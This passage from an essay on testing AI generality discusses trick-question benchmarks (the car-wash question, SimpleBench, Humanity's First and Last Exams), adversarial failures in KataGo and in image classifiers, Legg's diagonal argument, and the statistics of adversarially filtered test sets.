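where *p* is the probability a model gives to each answer. A positive score means that the model favours walking. The experiment varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. For a model that understood the problem, distance would be irrelevant and the car-wash score would stay negative throughout. In all seven models, though, the score changed with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the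 whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car acted as one consideration among several, and in six of the seven models a short distance outweighed it.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving in all six wordings of the question. It had answered correctly only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, so how a question is asked can reverse a model's result.

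A prompt can also patch a failure like this. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never got the bare question right in 20 attempts. When told to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result in order, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%, and combining all the additions raised it to 100%. But a patch of this kind is only useful if it survives ordinary use. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Sonnet 4.6, found that the same four-step instruction worked 100 times out of 100 by itself but at most 30% of the time inside the kind of long prompt that a commercial product uses.

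In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. This is weak evidence about the best models, since several of them had answered reliably from the start. Testing those models on other problems of the same type would be more informative.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July with 1,145 new questions. Each invites a calculation about a plan that a hidden flaw makes impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not provide a plan anyway. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten, passed only 44.5%.

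This is good evidence that success on one famous question doesn't carry over to others like it. Wu and colleagues rewrote questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones it failed, so the results are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Some of the failures are also debatable, since in 13.5% of cases Opus 4.7 noticed the problem and helped anyway, which a user might not mind. Models usually answered correctly when asked about the underlying facts without the distracting task, and a short additional instruction prevented many of the failures. The study did not include the stronger models released in the autumn.

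### Trick questions and the human baseline

SimpleBench is a broader set of questions that people find fairly easy and models used to get wrong. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and linguistic traps, each with six options. A model's score is its average over five runs. Nine people without special training scored 83.7%. In the first published results, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. Claude Fable led with 81.9% in June 2026, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

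The models have since caught up. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro as of 8 September.

The models' three-point lead is weak evidence that they do better than people on SimpleBench. Nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on the human score would be about five points either way, and it is probably larger because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. But the result is enough to stop using SimpleBench as an example of something that people can do and the best models can't.

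### Failures found in the second half of 2026

The most systematic collection of new failures is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November. The team began with embarrassing mistakes that users had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variations.

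The top five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The researchers also measured how often a model stayed correct across repeated attempts and across the variations in a family of questions. The top five averaged 85.8% on that measure, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

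These are mostly failures of consistency. Each of the top five models got something right in every task family. An obvious weakness has to be repeatable, so miscounting mugs once in thirty attempts isn't one. There could still be a few questions that a model nearly always gets wrong but that don't show up in the average, and these most likely involve pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols.

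The exam also offers indirect evidence about the older failures. Only three of its 136 families test basic arithmetic, possibly because few such questions still caused any of the five models to fail. Eight more test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, which is close to what the Tower of Hanoi requires. Since most of the errors were visual, the best models of late 2026 probably do well on altered school mathematics and short rule-following puzzles. They may still be misled by some irrelevant sentences or make mistakes in a sequence of a thousand moves.

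*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google's three-week public contest, which offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. The contest comes close to the second half of Hassabis's proposal, but with volunteers instead of eminent experts.

Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) found a different weakness in *DrivingBench*, in which four models steered a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park, using images from its cameras. The car could keep moving while a model worked out what to do, so slow reasoning was a handicap. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each and never got past halfway.

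This would be easy for someone with a driving licence. The result still needs careful interpretation, because the wording of the task and the format of the controls affected whether the models would drive at all, and two of the four improved considerably with practice. It is also evidence against generality only under some definitions. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leaves out physical skills.

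Learning over a long period may be another weak point. Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. These were models from the spring, and the harness may explain part of the result. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. The card game would be worth repeating with Astra and a harness that preserves its reasoning before anyone concludes that models can't learn from experience.

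### Which failures lasted

More capable models have overcome some of these failures. SimpleBench is the best example, because no single fix could have raised scores across its more than 200 varied questions. Besides general progress, training on similar questions may have contributed, since some of the questions are public. River crossings are only a partial example, because many of the original failures were mistakes in the test. The driving failure may be the next one that models overcome, since one model has already completed the course.

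Developers and users have patched other failures one at a time. KataGo's developer added positions from each new attack to its training, and Jo found instructions that solved the car-wash question. These patches worked on the cases they were made for, but the KataGo patch failed against a slightly different ring, and the car-wash instructions failed inside a longer prompt.

The most worrying failures are those that came back in a new form. The ring attack returned after every repair that Tseng and colleagues tried, at least up to 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 never got the car wash question wrong but still failed more than half of the new questions built on the same idea. The 2024 failures on questions with irrelevant sentences may also belong to this group, since Wu and colleagues found that models did worse as a question contained more irrelevant numbers. A tester with limited time should therefore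 begin with variations on flaws that developers believe they have fixed.

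## When a failure counts: the comparison with people

If any failure disqualified a system, nothing could pass, including people. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a short proof of this for one simple task, guessing the next symbol in a sequence. He published it long before he proposed searching for flaws.

### A sequence to defeat any predictor

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses what comes next. He wanted to know whether one program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. It can't, because anyone who can run the program can build a sequence that it gets wrong every time. They run it on the sequence so far, see what it guesses, and write down the other symbol. If *p*(*x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ) is the program's guess after *n* symbols, the rule is

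*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ)

Mathematicians call this kind of construction a diagonal argument. To see it at work, take a program that guesses whichever symbol has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Sequence so far | Program's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 10101…, and the program never gets a symbol right. Suppose its developer improves it so that it finds the previous occurrence of the latest symbol and guesses the symbol that followed it (or 0 if there is no previous occurrence). The new version makes only two mistakes on 10101…. But the same construction, applied to this version, gives 110110011001100…, and the new version gets every symbol of that sequence wrong.

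Guessing at random helps the program only a little, because the builder can estimate which symbol it is less likely to guess and write that one. The program then does no better than chance. Zhu and Kinzel show more generally, in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, that whenever a predictor beats chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated.

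More powerful programs also fail, but on more complicated sequences. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by the predictor's own code plus a few lines that flip its guesses, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore have about that complexity itself. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data, can learn every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that even this method would fail on some sequences that no computer can generate.

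Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* turns the argument into a game. One program tries to predict the next symbol of a second program, which tries to evade prediction, and each sees the other's past moves. Hibbard proved that either side eventually wins every round if it has enough computing power to simulate all the opponents it might face. In his experiments with simple programs, the winner of each round gained memory and the loser lost it, and one side usually ended up with all of it. He later suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by which opponents it can beat, an idea that *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops further. Some opponent can beat any agent, so this measure seems more informative than whether an agent can be beaten at all.

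The definition of an obvious weakness includes the effort needed to find it, because a tester with far more computing power than the system can probably find some way to defeat it. The attack on KataGo was more damning because it took much less computing power than training KataGo did.

### A sentence that Lucas can't assert

The proof would also apply to a person if a person's guesses come from a computable process, but nobody can run a copy of a brain to flip its guesses. For people, a sentence can serve as the adversarial task instead. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the human mind can't be a machine. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a person could see that this statement was true, while the corresponding machine could not.

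Whiteley answered Lucas the next year with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives in slightly different words. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction.

Nobody thinks less of Lucas's mind for this, because the sentence names him and anyone could write one that names somebody else. It would be just as unfair to hold a failure against a machine if the task was built around that machine and we could build an equivalent one for any person.

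A program's failure to continue the sequence 10101… counts, even if a tester built the sequence to make that program fail. People who have never heard of the program can continue the sequence at a glance. For a much better predictor, the same construction would probably produce a sequence that looks like noise. People couldn't continue that either, so the failure wouldn't count.

### Why the range of tasks has to be limited

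*The Relativity of AGI* proves a related result about scores. Suppose that a system must do well however a critic chooses to weight the tasks. The critic can put all the weight on the system's worst task, so the only score the system can guarantee is

min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are its scores on the individual tasks. Adding one task that the system fails completely brings this down to zero. The paper concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one matters.

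Its summary also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail, but the proof shows less than that. If a test tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails almost none, the critic has to shift about 5% of the weight onto a task the system fails. Legg's rule tolerates no failures, so one failed task is enough to fail the system, however little weight the task has. The result under his rule therefore depends on which tasks the testers may use, and a system can pass only because they are restricted to things people can typically do.

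### Images that mislead people

Self-referring sentences are a special case, but people might also fail at ordinary tasks designed to mislead them. Altered photographs are the best-studied example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether alterations that fool image classifiers also fool people. Researchers can compute such alterations from a network's internals but not from a brain, so the team looked for alterations that fooled ten networks at once, hoping that these would also work on people. The team also blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye.

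In one experiment, 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", after each picture. Some pictures carried an alteration that made networks choose the wrong animal. Others carried the same alteration upside down, which adds as much visual noise but largely fails to fool networks.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in this design, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the alteration may simply have covered up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. When people could look for as long as they liked, they still made mistakes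 13.5% of the time with the alteration the right way up, against 8.9% with it upside down, and the researchers accept that covering up could explain some of the original effect.

They ran three more experiments to avoid this problem, with nearly 400 people in each. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. The photograph might show something else, so its real content didn't favour either version. Some alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

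This is good evidence that the alterations influence people, but the influence is slight. The same alterations make networks change their answers, while a person looking normally still sees the cat. People therefore still identify what is in altered photographs much more reliably than the classifiers in these studies do.

Still, the comparison is biased in people's favour, because the researchers optimised the attack against networks and only then tried it on humans. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan came closer to attacking people directly in 2020, when they trained adversaries to steer human choices. Veerabadran and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial images if it sometimes makes mistakes with ordinary noise. If that is right, some images would badly mislead people, but nobody knows how to find them.

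Alan Turing warned against taking too much pleasure in a machine's mistakes, because "we too often give wrong answers ourselves" (quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Refuting Lucas*).

### Performance and competence

Someone who sees a cat for 63 milliseconds and mistakes it for a dog still knows what cats look like. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied the old distinction between competence and performance to such cases. Competence is the knowledge or ability that a person or machine has, and performance is what it manages to show under particular conditions. A failure of performance may come from the conditions rather than from a lack of competence.

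The time limit is one such condition, and the required form of the answer is another. An image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't reply that it sees a daisy with an odd patch in one corner. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled machines, including some from an attack that can make a classifier call a daisy a jaguar by changing 2% of the pixels near the edge. When people also had to choose between labels, their choices agreed to some extent with the machines'. Veerabadran and colleagues report that other researchers have since argued that the agreement is weak and depends on which images are chosen. Even so, people and machines may have seemed to see the images differently partly because they were asked different questions.

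Instructions also matter, because adding a short one to the trick questions about impossible plans was often enough to get models to use facts they had already learned.

A developer could use this distinction to excuse almost any failure by saying that the system has the ability but didn't show it. A tester can check this claim by changing one condition at a time, such as the format, the wording or the time allowed, without hinting at the answer. If the system then succeeds reliably, it had the ability. If it succeeds only after the tester points out the crucial fact, it lacked at least the ability to notice that fact.

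An explanation of this kind doesn't always excuse the failure. Most people don't need a special instruction to notice that a slotted spoon won't hold water. A system that does need one has a weakness that the comparison group lacks, even though it knows what a slotted spoon is. For the comparison to be fair, people and the system should get the same help. Elsayed and colleagues made a serious attempt at this by processing the networks' input roughly as a human eye would and showing people the images only briefly.

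### Hard cases for the definition

A blind person fails a puzzle printed on paper every time because she can't see it. Her failure is easy to discover, and sighted people find the puzzle easy, so by the letter of the definition she has an obvious weakness. But if she solves the same puzzle in raised shapes, there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

A system that accepts only text should get the same treatment. Its failure on a picture puzzle counts against its vision, and whether it also counts against its generality depends on the definition of AGI. The failure would lose it points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because visual processing is one of their ten abilities. The case is different if the system accepts pictures and misreads this one, because it had the same information as a sighted person.

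Letter counting is harder to judge. Language models usually read text in fragments of several letters. Suppose a system receives "strawberry" as two code numbers, one for "straw" and one for "berry", and answers that the word contains two *r*s. A tester can separate the letters with spaces and ask again. If the answer is now three, the system can count, and the format caused the error. But a system that knows how to spell the word could have written out the letters itself before counting. If it never does this unless told to, it can't recognise when it needs a different method. The format is therefore a good excuse only for a system that can't spell. Either way, the error doesn't prove that the system can't count.

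A slip that the system corrects on a second try isn't an obvious weakness, because it isn't repeatable. When critics objected that humans contradict themselves, Lucas similarly replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we usually drop them once we notice. But the tester has to check that the correction is real. If a question has two possible answers, a system that switches answers whenever it's challenged will "correct" every mistake. It will also abandon every right answer, so the tester should challenge some right answers too.

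Some tasks are easy only for a machine, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers in a second. Failing at this doesn't clearly show a weakness in a system, because people fail too, and succeeding doesn't make up for a weakness elsewhere. The system and the person need to be compared under the same conditions. A careful adult can do the multiplication with pencil and paper in half an hour, so a system with equivalent time and tools should manage it too.

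In all these cases people determine whether a task is easy, but they don't have to determine which answer is right. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry are bad at this, but the correct answer doesn't depend on what they say.

### The dispute over whether people are general

Some researchers think people are the wrong standard because human intelligence isn't general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He said that we seem general to ourselves because we are general "in all of the problems that we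 can imagine", and that there are many we can't imagine (Fast Company, 2025).

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

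LeCun answered at greater length the next year in a paper with three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. A program that beats him easily is not particularly hard to write. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a universal computer, and say that even if it were, people with limited memory, time and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would replace AGI with the goal of building a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system adapts to new tasks.

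LeCun's side is right that people are not general across the space of all possible problems, and Hassabis concedes most of this. But a test can check whether a machine has the range of abilities that people have, even if that range is highly specialised. The proposal to measure adaptation is more useful than the argument about the word "general", since testers searching for flaws could examine how quickly a system learns.

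Hassabis's reply is also hard to reconcile with his own test. He told LeCun that AI foundation models, like brains, are approximately universal computers. If that were enough for generality, current models would already have it, and no failure found by experts could count against them. Yet a month later he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. His test must therefore measure what a system can do with realistic amounts of time and data, and there LeCun's point about limits applies to both people and machines.

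### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that large language models already have general intelligence and that odd failures don't rule this out. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say there is no sharp threshold, so we should look at how the evidence accumulates, as we do with people.

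Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The next level requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and his co-authors judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

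They also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own fields, or every ability found in nature, because people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but so do people, who have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions.

These examples don't conflict with Legg's test, because he already ignores failures that people share. Failures that people don't typically share are harder to judge. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a reader named David Duffy compares the gaps in language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. People with such conditions repeatedly fail at things that others find easy, but he doesn't think this means they lack general intelligence. His comparison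 strengthens the case that similar failures in language models don't rule it out either.

Many people are colour-blind, face-blind or dyslexic, or lack some other ability that most people have. If we applied Legg's rule to individuals, it would disqualify a large share of humanity. The rule must therefore test something more demanding than the general intelligence we credit to a particular person, namely whether a machine covers the whole typical human range. Someone can consistently believe that a system is generally intelligent in the sense used by Chen and his co-authors and that it would fail Legg's rule.

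Several philosophers replied at Daily Nous. Daniel Story objected that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. This criticism seems fair, although "almost" in their definition leaves them some room. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent, because a large enough look-up table could answer everything correctly without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's answers, we rely on knowing that a human brain produced them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do. But no search for flaws would find any in Maudlin's table, since by assumption it has none, so his objection concerns what intelligence is and leaves open what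 a system can do.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus focused more on capability in their reply in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. They point out that pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, without showing any wider ability to reason.

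Their evidence about confidence is more relevant to odd failures. In one study they cite, people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were, and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. A commenter at Daily Nous argued similarly that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers may be wrong, and her real mistakes would probably match, but a model's mistakes are much harder to predict. The study used older models, and someone should repeat it with current ones. If the difference persists, success on hard tasks is weaker evidence that a model can do easy ones than it would be for a person, so testers have to try the easy ones as well.

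## What is measured when questions are kept because a model fails them

Adversarial filtering keeps only the test questions that one or more chosen models answer wrongly. Researchers adopted it around 2018, when models were reaching human scores on ordinary benchmarks. It reliably produces harder tests, but some of the difficulty comes from the selection itself. A model's score on a filtered test depends on which models did the filtering, how much the scored model's errors overlap with theirs, and how many of the official answers are wrong.

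### Two ways to collect failures

The automatic method starts with a large set of questions and deletes the easy ones. SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019) used it for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with language models writing the wrong options. A later version, AFLite, needs one model to act as the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe how a round works:

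1. The adversary gets some training on the task and then converts each question into a list of numbers.
2. A program splits the questions at random, trains a simple classifier on the numbers from one part, and has it answer the other part. It repeats this many times with new splits.
3. For each question, the program works out what share of the classifiers answered correctly.
4. It deletes the questions with the highest shares, as long as they are above a set threshold.

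For example, with 100 classifiers and a threshold of 75%, a question that 90 of them got right could be deleted. The next round starts with the remaining questions, and the process stops when a round removes very few. The method had the sensible aim of removing questions that models can answer by a shortcut, such as telltale wording.

In the other method, people write new questions while a model tries to answer them. In Adversarial NLI, or ANLI (2020), the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a passage says that a museum closed its east wing in March and reopened it in June. A paid writer needs a statement that contradicts this and tries "Visitors walked through the east wing in April". The model answers immediately. If the model is right, the writer tries something subtler. If the model is wrong and other people confirm the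 writer's answer, the statement goes into the set. The researchers then train a new model on everything collected so far and start another round against it. ANLI had three rounds, the first against Google's BERT and the other two against RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook. Dynabench (2021) is a platform where such rounds can continue indefinitely.

These particular sets are now outdated. GPT-4 scored about 95% on HellaSwag in 2023, roughly the human level. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists more than 30 current and retired tests, and none of these sets is among them. But researchers still build tests by collecting questions that models fail, so the problems with the method still matter.

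### How selection separates equal models

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 10,000 questions correctly. Someone keeps the 2,000 questions that A got wrong and discards the rest. A scores zero on the new test by construction, and B's score is

(number of A's failures that B gets right) / 2,000

Suppose models A and B each fail 2,000 of 10,000 questions, and only the questions A fails are kept. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B gets 80% of the kept questions right, because they are no harder for B than the others. If 1,200 of B's 2,000 errors are among them, B scores 40%. If the two models fail exactly the same questions, B scores zero, as A does.

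So two equally good models can score 80 points apart on the test, and filtering with B instead of A would reverse their order. Even a worse model, one that answers only 60% of the original questions correctly, would score 60% on the filtered test and easily beat A if its errors were unrelated to A's.

Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which causes another distortion. Suppose A always gets 7,000 of the questions right, never gets 1,000 right, and gets the other 2,000 right half the time. It will fail about 2,000 on a single run, and half of these will be questions it sometimes gets right. On a second run through the 2,000 failures, A will answer about 500 correctly. Its score rises from zero to 25% although the model has not changed.

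The filtered test also magnifies real progress. If A's successor can answer every question A could, plus 1,100 of the 2,000 that A failed, the score rises from 80% to 91% on the original questions but from zero to 55% on the filtered test.

Filtering questions with several models makes the test less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but it still puts all of them at a disadvantage against models that were not used to filter.

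### How wrong answer keys accumulate

A test's answer key lists the answers that its makers treat as correct. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the key is wrong on 200 of them, and a model correctly answers 99% of the other 9,800. The model misses 98 of those. It is also marked wrong on the 200 faulty questions, because its correct answers don't match the key. If the test's makers keep only the questions the model is marked wrong on, they keep 298, and 200 of those, about two thirds, are faulty.

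If *e* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of faulty questions among its failures is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

This assumes that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. With 2% of keys wrong, the formula gives:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Faulty share of its failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 17% |
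| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

In every row, 2% of the questions in the original set have wrong answer keys. As the filtering model gets better, these questions make up a larger share of the ones it fails. Questions with two defensible answers accumulate in much the same way, since a good model will often choose the one that isn't in the key.

### The experiment with 18 models

Phang and colleagues looked for these effects in four sets of questions that nobody had filtered adversarially, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about everyday situations. They ran AFLite on each set with each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

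Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. On MNLI, one of the two sets of questions about sentences, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. This is evidence that the models shared many of their errors, because otherwise filtering would have lowered only the adversary's score.

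AFLite's filtering hurt the adversary, the model used to filter the questions, more than it hurt other models. When a model was tested on a set filtered using that same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The tested copies were trained separately on the task and shared only their starting point with the adversary. A new version of a model may therefore be at a disadvantage on a set filtered using its predecessor.

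The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model up several places.

ANLI showed a similar pattern. In the two rounds that people wrote against RoBERTa, a retrained RoBERTa scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance and only the largest scored above it. There were too few such test sets to draw a firm conclusion.

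The clearest sign of faulty questions came from the two sets about sentences. Five people had labelled each question in these sets, and the original makers had kept it if at least three agreed. The stronger the adversary used for filtering, the less these people had agreed about the questions that survived. They had agreed strongly about the questions that AFLite removed first. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but in any of these cases, comparisons between models came to depend on questions that people disputed.

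The models in this experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The exact numbers therefore don't carry over to the models of 2026, although the arithmetic behind the effects does.

One of the researchers, Samuel Bowman, had made a broader objection earlier in 2021 with George Dahl. They argued that adversarially built test sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. This is a strong argument against using such sets to rank models, but a weaker one against using them to find flaws, which doesn't require a representative score.

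Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues studied the effect of training on such questions. They randomly assigned people to write questions either against a model or without one, then trained models on those questions. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on questions from various other sources. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on an adversarial test without making it more capable in general. Phang and colleagues mention later work in which training on many successive rounds of questions gave better results, so the harm may come partly from using too few rounds.

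### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

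Contributors had to try each text question on six leading models before submitting it, and each question with a picture on four. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple choice, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers.

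The scores at launch were:

| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The four models used to filter the questions scored above zero mainly because their answers vary from run to run. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress.

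Grok 2's score is more informative. Grok 2 was not used to filter the questions, so it should have scored far higher than the filter models if its errors had been unrelated to theirs. Instead, it scored lower than three of the four. The models of the time must have failed largely the same questions, so the exam was hard for all of them and not just for those used as filters. It is less clear why o3-mini outscored o1. It may have been the better model on these questions, or it may have benefited from not being a filter.

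Some of the shared failures were errors in the exam. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers didn't expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A low error rate among the submissions could therefore become a high one in the exam. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and the models' answers matched none of those keys, these questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

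The organisers' own audits found a similar rate. Experts checked two samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could reply. Between the two checks, the organisers removed or revised problem questions. They estimated that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the official answer is wrong, since in several cases only one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed it.

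Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They judged 668 questions sound, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many corrections changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, but others reversed the answer. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the larger model should accept if both are the same model. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

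Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%. On only the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it went from 14% to 52%. Since the other questions stayed the same, the two gains imply that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text questions used for these scores.

Probably fewer than a quarter of the questions were broken. The team used answers from leading models to help find and repair faulty questions, which could have shifted some answer keys towards the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the work. Even so, the gain of 38 points on the changed questions is too large for this bias alone to explain.

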